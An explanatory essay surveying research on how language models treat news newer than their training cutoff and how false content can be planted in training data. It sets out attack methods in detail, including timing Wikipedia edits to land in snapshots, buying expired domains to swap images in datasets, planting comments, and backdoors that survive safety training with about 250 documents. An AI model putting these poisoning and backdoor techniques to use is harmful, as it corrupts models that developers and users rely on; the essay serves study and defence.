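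The evidence is the same in both cases, so the error comes from the model's starting assumption. People can use a model only after its training ends, and most use comes months or years later. A model should therefore start out nearly certain that time has passed since its cutoff and that many events are missing from its training data. It still doesn't have to believe any particular report. A new phone number for an airline deserves as much suspicion as before, but being newer than the cutoff isn't a reason to think it's fake.

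The model's distrust of the screenshots is easier to defend, since a user can easily forge a screenshot. The headlines came through a tool the user didn't control, so they were better evidence of the date, even if they contained much the same news as the screenshots.

### When a correct document doesn't change the answer

A model can also keep its old answer without ever calling the new document false. Models differ enormously in how well they take up corrections. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, asked questions that take several facts to answer, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. They found out which of the facts each model had wrong, put the correct ones in the prompt and asked again. To pass, a model had to give the right answer and use every necessary fact in its reasoning. On questions built from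 recent Wikidata entries, the pass rates were:

| Model | Without the new facts | With the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% |

Size can't explain this, since the Llama model is over six times as large as the Qwen model. Strict marking can't explain it either, because Llama's share of correct final answers rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%.

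Feng and colleagues also report that supplying correct facts sometimes made performance worse. Some of the decline comes from how the answers were marked. With extended reasoning on, Qwen-3 1.7B's pass rate in mathematics fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, even though its share of correct final answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. Other losses appear to be real drops in accuracy. For example, when Llama 3.2 11B had to look up the new facts in an external memory, its share of correct answers to the Wikidata questions fell from 32.6% to 22.0%.

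Long prompts also caused failures. When the prompt held the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, Qwen-3 1.7B passed only 22.2% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. A model may therefore fail to use a new fact because it missed that fact among hundreds of others, even if it has no preference for the old one.

Ideally, models would give up their old answers most readily on subjects that change often. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether they do. DynamicQA found that changeable facts were harder to correct with a document than stable ones, while MuLan found they were easier. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) ran each study's tests on the other's questions. One measure was how far a document shifts the spread of a model's answers. For Llama 2, the shift on DynamicQA's questions was 6.6 for changeable facts and 6.9 for stable ones. On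 MuLan's questions it was 7.1 for changeable facts and 6.0 for stable ones, so the order reversed even though the model and measure were the same.

MuLan probably has the better set of questions. DynamicQA counted a fact as changeable if Wikipedia editors had often edited it, which can include fixed facts such as the name of a film's director. MuLan chose relations whose answers change over time, and Dey and colleagues found that MuLan's conclusion held under both studies' methods. But MuLan's test began with the word "Imagine", and a model that answers as if an imagined fact were true won't necessarily accept a real one.

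Experiments with invented contradictions may also overstate how often models fail to update. *BlindToChange* cites 2024 work by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real corrective documents and found fewer such failures than earlier studies had suggested. Failure was more likely if the old, wrong answer also appeared in the document. News about new office-holders is prone to this problem because it usually names the person who is leaving.

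Keeping the trained answer is sometimes right. In a study that Pham and Tran cite, models' own knowledge was right in 47.4% of its conflicts with passages from a commercial search engine. A model that always deferred to the passage would have lost those correct answers. But for facts that change, where the fetched text is usually newer and authoritative, Pham and Tran recommend assuming that it is right at least 90% of the time, and they don't support using the model's memory to correct it.

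None of these experiments measures how often a model calls a true report false. *RealFactBench* (2025) comes closer, because it asks models to check claims. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from after its cutoff. But accuracy combines two kinds of error, rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, and the newer claims may have been harder.

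### Changes that nobody mentions

Current systems with search on are good at confirming a change when someone asks about it. *BlindToChange* tested eight leading models on recent deaths and departures from office. In nearly all set-ups, models at high reasoning effort answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about the deaths correctly.

The test then included requests that depended on the change without mentioning it. For example, one request was for a few veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword. A model fails if it suggests Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026. When models used their own search tools, median accuracy on such requests was 27.5 points lower than on direct questions at high effort and 40.5 points lower at low effort. For people who had left office, the gaps were 15.0 and 18.7 points, respectively.

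These figures overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers kept a request only if the model, with search off, had suggested the person in all three of its answers, so the model was already very likely to suggest that person. In 13 of the 15 set-ups that the researchers analysed, at least 75% of the failures on deaths came from models that ran no search capable of revealing the death, so they never saw the news and couldn't have rejected it.

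The gap between deaths and departures probably reflects how often each happens. Office-holders change routinely, and the models checked on them more often. Focusing checks on facts that change often is a sensible way to save effort, but *BlindToChange* points out that a rare change can matter more than a common one, since a death rules out every suggestion that involves the person. When deciding whether to check a fact, a model should also consider how much of its answer depends on it.

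More reasoning effort helped, almost entirely because it led models to search. For news of deaths, it reduced failures in which the model made no relevant search by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points.

### Telling the model the date

The easiest remedy is to put the date in the prompt. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* looked at questions for which four open-weight models preferred an outdated answer but could give the newer one when prompted differently. Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61–81% of those cases. The researchers had selected these questions beforehand, so the figure doesn't show how a date would affect questions the models already answered correctly. Their attempt to detect conflicts between old and new answers automatically did little better than chance.

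Van Adrichem and colleagues prompted a small OLMo 2 model with the line "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the matching year 50.7% of the time, which rose to 94.6% after fine-tuning on examples that contained such a line. However, its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases, so it could name the right year and still write as if it were another.

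This matters less in practice, because nobody needs a chatbot to act as if the year were 1900 or 2250. The year implied by the model's tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, and it matched the prompt when the prompt gave 2029. Larger models did better, though not consistently, and Qwen3.5-27B had the best result, 53.3%. A gap of a year or two between training and use should be easier to handle than most of the gaps in this test.

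Something similar may still happen in practice. *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, another post on Google's developer forum, quotes the model's comments on a document that cited news stories from January and March 2025. The comments gave the current date as 3 April 2025, yet they advised rewriting accurate accounts of events from those earlier months as "future possibilities".

Gemini 3 also had the correct date when it treated the newsletter as fiction, so the date alone may not be enough. Developers can add instructions saying that real events have happened since the model's cutoff. Stressing this too strongly could reinforce any preference a model already has for pages that claim newer dates.

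## How can false content be timed to enter training data?

A model that keeps its trained answer when a new page contradicts it is hard to fool with planted pages. But if the false claim was already in its training data, the model will keep giving the planted answer even when it reads a true one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that can get false content into training data, even though the collections are enormous and outsiders rarely know which pages a developer will use. One depends on knowing when a collection copies a page, and the other on knowing which web addresses a collection lists.

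### An edit that outlives its correction

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site, so they usually train on the snapshots it publishes, which are complete copies of its articles. If an article contains a false sentence when it is copied, the sentence stays in that snapshot for good, even if an editor deletes it from the site ten minutes later. An attacker can time an edit to exploit this, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

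Let t be the time at which the process copies an article, e the time of the false edit, and Δ the detection delay, which is how long it takes someone to notice the edit and undo it. The edit gets into the snapshot if

t − Δ ≤ e ≤ t.

Suppose the process copies an article at 2:00 and editors take 20 minutes to remove a false edit. The copy will include a false edit made at 1:50, even though editors remove it from the site at 2:10. It will not include one made at 1:30, which editors remove at 1:50, or one made at 2:05, after the article was copied.

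An attacker therefore has to predict fairly well when a snapshot will reach a given article. When Carlini and colleagues did their study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, which took nearly a day. Each snapshot went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a particular one.

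They estimated Δ from 18 months of public edit records by searching for the comments editors typically leave when they undo an edit. About half of these reversals came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day. The slow ones pulled the average up to 2.5 hours.

An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, while editing too early gives editors time to undo the change. To combine the two estimates, the researchers chose the timing margin that gave the most successes across all articles and counted doubtful cases as failures. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

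That figure assumes one false edit to every article, which Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would prevent. It is more useful as the average chance that a single timed edit succeeds, about 1 in 15. Someone targeting only one article could also try again at the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They based the estimate on how long other people's bad edits lasted before somebody undid them, so it leaves out edits that were never undone. A false claim that no editor notices will be in every later snapshot, so its author doesn't need to time the edit.

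Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Across the 35, the estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the copying time is easier to predict.

How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early Google language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). These shares measure different things, but that alone can't explain such a large fall. Carlini and colleagues say that collections in other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia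 more heavily and are often easier to attack.

Frontrunning also works even when a system simply prefers older pages, because an article started in 2004 may contain a sentence added eight minutes before the snapshot.

### Old addresses with new owners

Some maintainers of image collections don't distribute the images, because the collections are too large or raise copyright and privacy concerns. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for example, are lists of hundreds of millions of web addresses, each with a caption for the image found there. Anyone who wants to train a model on such a collection has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list.

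Some of the websites that an image collection links to will have gone by the time people download the images. Website owners effectively rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take the name over. The new owner can put a different image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards will receive it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the later users see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the collection, since the new image can stay up for as long as the attacker pays for the domain.

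In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images, by buying domains that cost $60 a year. For up to $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten collections. The paper's table has slightly different minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%, and includes three more collections. The rows below come from that table, except the last column, which is the minimum share multiplied by the size of the collection.

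| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

Older collections are generally more exposed because more of their websites have had time to disappear. COYO-700M is an exception because its maintainers spent nearly a year compiling it, and some of the earliest addresses expired before its release. On the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

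However, the pattern by age holds only for the share of a dataset that an attacker can control, not for the number of images. For $1,000, an attacker can control about 190 images in PubFig, a small collection of celebrity faces, and about a thousand times as many in LAION-400M.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten collections and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images. With 1,000 replacements for each target, or 0.00025% of the collection, the model mislabeled 60% of the images they had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter flagged about 90% of their chosen harmless images as unsafe.

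This method shows that attackers can exploit old entries as well as new ones, though they can't change the captions and so can't use it to teach a chatbot the wrong name for Home Depot's chief executive. Giving extra weight to long-established addresses makes expired ones more valuable to an attacker, which is another reason to date the content rather than the address.

### What has changed since 2023

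Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten collections, and six now come with cryptographic hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Practically any change to the file produces a different hash, so someone who downloads an image can check that it is the one the maintainers saw. The researchers also added this as an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three collections that came out after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

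The reason for the reluctance is that websites often resize, crop and recompress their images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless, to exclude the few that an attacker might have replaced. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because, Carlini and colleagues write, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

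Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation decided to make them monthly and stop the mid-month run (Wikimedia, 2026). It also began publishing files from a new system that, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, draws on a stored table of page histories. The old system still produces the widely used file that contains just the articles and a few related pages. Carlini and colleagues had suggested delaying snapshots or randomising their order, but the discussion of the change mentions neither and gives greater stability as the reason for preferring the new files.

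Monthly snapshots halve the number of chances an attacker gets in a year, but a poisoned snapshot remains the latest one for longer. The 6.5% estimate was based on the old system's timing, so it may not apply to the new files.

Large customers can avoid the public schedule by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers snapshots at times the customer sets and a live stream of every change. An outsider would find a private schedule much harder to predict. A live stream delivers false edits within moments, but it also delivers the corrections, so the copy is wrong only for about as long as the site is. A false edit can still enter the training data if the developer freezes the copy before the correction arrives.

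Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that anyone had carried out split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of the millions of domains whose images had changed. Frontrunning would be harder to recognise. Wikipedia publicly records the time of each edit, but a deliberate edit just before a snapshot looks the same as vandalism that happened to come at that moment. Researchers have since traced planted content into training collections, but it shows no sign of having been timed.

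### Planting without a schedule

Timing matters only if somebody is likely to remove the false content, as is usually the case on Wikipedia. If the attacker owns the website, nobody else can correct it, so Δ has no limit and any crawl can collect the false content.

Common Crawl, another possible target, holds over 300 billion pages and gains 3 to 5 billion each month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Carlini and colleagues point out that no editor checks it for malicious changes and no trusted version of the web exists to compare it with. Each crawl is a snapshot, so a page can stay in the archive long after its owner deletes it.

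Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an attacker adds to other people's websites, as public comments, would end up in a training collection. They put no comments on real websites. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl, found that 3.4% had comments, and replaced those comments with planted text in their own copies. Then they ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The planted text survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

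0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% (the paper's introduction has 0.15%).

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison only holds for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, since 0.13% is the chance of success for each page tried. Most of the losses also had nothing to do with the attack. Their filters weren't reacting to the planted claims, since even pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time.

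Planted text can reach the training data and still have little influence on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model rated the favoured answer as more likely. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, that rate rose by 19.0 percentage points in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, the increase shrank to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so extrapolating to them in either direction would be risky.

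Some people openly plant text for crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of tools built by opponents of AI. "Tarpits" trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time, while a service called Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate errors. In Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 distinct documents produced by such tools, from three websites all run by the tools' developers.

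Only 14 of those documents came from Poison Fountain. The rest were tarpit pages, which are mostly nonsense and weren't written to make a model believe anything in particular. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a public training collection made from Common Crawl. They found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents, and the crawler had collected it in 2025. They didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. But the FineWeb page shows that content from an adversary's website can reach a released training collection without anyone predicting when the crawler will come.

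### Propaganda written for machines

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to get false content into training data on a large scale. A French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model of the same name. Most investigators infer from this volume that the sites are meant for machines rather than human readers.

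Reports about the network often confuse training with retrieval. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The headline refers to training data, but the passage the article quotes from NewsGuard is about "retrieved data". A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have just found it in a search rather than learned it in training.

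*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, counts the English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a web archive used as training data. It found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 billion items that DFRLab says each crawl contains. But the pages could be a large share of what the archive holds on some obscure claim about Ukraine, and that probably matters more than their share of the whole crawl.

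Whether any model has learned from these pages is unclear. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that hasn't had the usual fine-tuning for conversation, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. But the model's stated cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab had to use older propaganda:

- The model reproduced a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
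- It reproduced nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It recalled phone numbers and addresses from announcements by public relations firms with links to Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese influence operation.

DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in a model's training data. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta filtered the pages out, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The RT result is firmer evidence that propaganda reaches a model's weights, but it isn't evidence of an attack on training data, since RT publishes for human readers too. The phone numbers may all be genuine, but a false one could enter the weights in the same way.

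The main sceptical reply is *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study that put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Almost all the Pravda citations in the study came in answers to very specific questions on which reliable sources had published little. The study therefore attributes the errors to these gaps in coverage, or "data voids", and finds little evidence of deliberate "grooming".

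These explanations are compatible, because planted pages have the least competition on subjects that reliable sources ignore. According to the study, someone may also create a data void on purpose. The chatbots it tested could search the web, so low rates in April 2025 don't reveal much about what later models will learn from pages that Common Crawl archived that year.

Languages with little text online are probably the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of web text in FineWeb that comes from state media, which reached 17.8% for Uyghur. Governments may have published most of this text for their own citizens, not to influence AI. But the figure shows that a few determined publishers can supply a large part of a small language's training data. Graf and colleagues expect planted content to reach high concentrations more easily in such languages.

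Developers can exclude known propaganda sites, as *TildeOpen LLM* did with domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But a domain filter can't remove a claim repeated on a site the developer trusts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages as sources. If an editor adds a false claim from a Pravda page to an article, the claim can enter training data through Wikipedia's snapshots.

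## Does a model give more weight to what it learned last?

A developer who updates an existing model on this month's web pages puts all the newest text, true and false, at the end of training. If models give more weight to what they learned last, the update will bias the model towards that text, even though nobody decided that it should.

### A trace of training order

Models keep some trace of when they learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one, so that the model couldn't use what it had learned in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on one group after another, with five passes through each group's material. Then they asked the model what each name meant, a question the fine-tuning hadn't included,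 and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

In a suitable two-dimensional view, the average activations for the six groups lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. Four runs with different names gave nearly parallel lines, so the researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the pretrained model.

Averages can line up even if the individual names overlap heavily, so they also trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model. It computes

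P(late) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted to examples with known answers. The researchers fitted each probe on 80% of the names in two groups and tested it on the rest. Probes told the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, and accuracy was about 80% for more natural names such as "prickly cyan mouse".

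This signal might reflect the first or the last time the model saw a name. In a re-exposure test, the researchers trained the finished model on one of the six groups again, and that group's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. That rules out first exposure, but last exposure doesn't fully explain the signal either. Training on one group 15 times instead of five also moved its average towards the recent end. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, when the model had seen every name equally recently, probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

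A model can also learn to report this information. In a separate experiment with two groups, the researchers fine-tuned the model to identify the stage at which it had learned a name, and it was right for 79.8% of the names left out of the fine-tuning. They don't claim that models use the signal when answering ordinary questions. They also never taught the model two conflicting facts, so the experiments don't show that it gives more weight to the later one. The signal reflects the stage of training at which the model learned a name, not calendar time.

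The signal is also much weaker for individual claims than for names. When every name appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each, probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed even that weak signal. Planted news about Home Depot resembles this case, because a model will have read about the company throughout its training.

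### Does late poison work better?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested planted text directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their main experiments planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The trigger made the model produce gibberish.

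For models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents weren't enough at any size. An attacker planting a backdoor therefore needs a certain number of documents rather than a certain share of the data. A false fact may well need more documents, because other pages state the true one, whereas nobody else writes about an invented trigger.

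Those documents were scattered at random, so to test timing, the researchers took saved copies of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end. They trained each copy on batches of only poisoned data, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three copies learned this after about four batches, so starting late gave the attacker no advantage in teaching the backdoor.

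What matters to an attacker, though, is how much of the backdoor is left when training ends. When the researchers went on training the latest copy on clean text, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps:

success rate ≈ a − b · log(steps).

On such a curve, the backdoor weakens as much between the 10th step and the 100th as between the 100th and the 1,000th. *FOREVER* (2026), a paper on continual learning, cites other work that found the same general pattern, with forgetting fast at first and then slower. Late poison should therefore have an advantage at the end of training, mostly over poison from slightly earlier. But the curve covers only about 1,000 steps, and Pythia's pretraining took 143,000, so it is little evidence about poison from the middle of a long run.

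How the poisoned samples were spaced mattered less than how many there were. Packing many into each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour. The attack's effect also wore off at different speeds under clean training depending on how the samples were arranged, but Souly and colleagues compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule.

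In fine-tuning, the effect of timing depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through the training data worked best, and the effect of those placed at the beginning mostly wore off. With a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked about as well as spreading them out. When the learning rate fell steadily, late examples mostly failed because the training steps had become so small. One result didn't fit the pattern: 20 examples worked at the beginning but not at the end, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

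Developers commonly lower the learning rate over a pretraining run, so the last documents don't necessarily have the most influence. If developers resume training later, they often raise the rate again, and the model then takes larger steps on the new text than it took on the last text of the original run.

### What later training removes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on chats and safety examples removes what an attacker planted in the pretraining text. They tried four attacks, each making up 0.1% of that text. They placed the poison at random positions, so their results don't show whether its timing within pretraining matters.

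Three of the four attacks survived safety training. One made models produce gibberish after a trigger, for up to 100% of prompts, and it still worked when the poison was only 0.001% of the text. Another made models reveal their prompts. The third taught false or biased beliefs, such as that California is larger than Texas or that HP printers are better than Epson ones. It needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about those subjects. The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, and safety training overwrote it.

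The likely reason is that safety training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests but includes little that would correct a false belief about printers. Souly and colleagues also found that examples directly opposing a planted behavior work quickly. When they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. A developer can prepare such examples for harmful requests, which are an obvious danger, but not for a false claim that nobody has noticed.

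Later training on unrelated material can leave earlier effects in place. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI affected how models behaved. The effects lasted through chat and safety training, and then through further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

But subject matter can't be the whole explanation. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the effect of planted text that favoured one company over another. Zhang and colleagues formatted their poison as chats, which may have helped it survive later training on chats. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, about 100,000 clean examples removed the backdoor almost completely, even though they didn't directly counter it.

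If training on text about the same subject corrects a false claim fastest, false claims about obscure subjects probably last longest. Later training data will include many true reports about Home Depot's chief executive to counter a false story, but it may never include a correction to a false telephone number for a small hotel.

### How firmly do models hold implanted facts?

A model may repeat a planted claim when asked directly but abandon it under questioning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold such beliefs. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

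The model often acted on the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. After fine-tuning on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, it used that temperature when writing software for a smart oven. Its belief weakened only slightly when the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. Most beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model. When the researchers put the false facts in the prompt instead, the model used them but often gave them up when challenged.

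Plausibility made a large difference. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it. False news about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, was much harder to dislodge. Nothing in the original training contradicted it, and the model had found many such stories plausible even before the fine-tuning.

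The model's activations gave a similar result. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to recognise false statements on topics the probes hadn't been trained on. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. So a linear probe can fail to distinguish plausible fake news from genuine knowledge.

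Krasheninnikov and colleagues wonder whether a model that discovers one implanted belief could use the training-order signal to find others it learned at the same time. But a developer's true updates would carry the same signal, so a model that distrusted everything it had learned recently would reject those too.

Few attackers could reproduce the conditions of this experiment. The Pravda network had about as many English-language pages in Common Crawl in late 2025 as Slocum and colleagues had documents for a single fact, but those pages covered many subjects and were a tiny part of the crawl. The fine-tuning also came last in training, and the researchers didn't try the same documents earlier, so the model's belief may be deep more because the fact was repeated than because it was learned last.

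### Updating a model on recent text

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that training order alone can make a model favour newer facts. Zhao and Zhu invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024, in which the person's employer changed about ten times. They trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on the same records shuffled. The date-ordered models did well on the latest facts but quickly lost accuracy on earlier ones, even when a question stated the year. The shuffled models did well on every period.

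The reason is that a model reading in date order has little need to notice dates. Two consecutive records about a person gave the same values about 99% of the time in date order, but only about 20% of the time after shuffling. Zhao and Zhu measure how much the year helps a model predict a fact within a stretch of training:

R = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year.

R was at most 0.01 bits per record when the records were in date order, compared with 0.69 bits after they were shuffled. So the model trained in date order learns who someone's employer is but makes little connection between the employer and a year, and each new employer replaces the previous one.

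Date-ordered models were also easier to change, needing 27–58% fewer training steps than shuffled models to replace a fact or learn one about a new person. The number of steps depends on how much more likely the old answer is at the start and how quickly training closes that gap. For one pair of small models, the gap was almost the same, but the date-ordered model's initial gradient (how strongly the first example pushes on the weights) was twice as large, and it needed 53 steps rather than 73. Since all the facts were invented, nothing in this process could favour true updates over false ones, so a model that learns corrections quickly probably learns planted falsehoods quickly too.

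Zhao and Zhu recommend shuffling older records and keeping recent ones in date order, which preserves history and makes current facts easy to replace. When they continued training Google's Gemma-2-9B this way, its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. That rise includes the gain from training on the records at all, whatever their order. The effect of order is clearer in later changes, which took 1.8 times as many steps when the model had been trained on the same records in shuffled order.

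Real updates are less extreme, because a new crawl of the web contains many old pages. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six models on educational web pages that Common Crawl had collected after the models' cutoffs. Only about 30–40% of the addresses in these crawls were new to Common Crawl. The researchers then tested the models on true-or-false questions drawn from daily news. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model's answer changed:

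| Model | Before cutoff: became right | Before cutoff: became wrong | After cutoff: became right | After cutoff: became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

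Many of the answers that became wrong were probably lucky guesses rather than facts the models forgot. A model can't forget events that happened after its cutoff, yet every model lost more right answers about those events than about older ones. Öncel and colleagues attribute the general lack of forgetting mainly to the old pages in the new crawls. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that deliberately replaying even 1% of the old data also markedly reduced forgetting.

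An update can still favour new claims without wiping out old knowledge. Recent pages name the new chief executive more often than the old one, the learning rate has usually gone back up, and little text on the subject comes later in training. Öncel and colleagues found that the gains from updating survived the chat fine-tuning that follows. A planted claim in the same crawl would have the same advantages, even over a true claim that hasn't changed. The old pages offer some protection, but only for well-known facts and not for subjects they don't cover.

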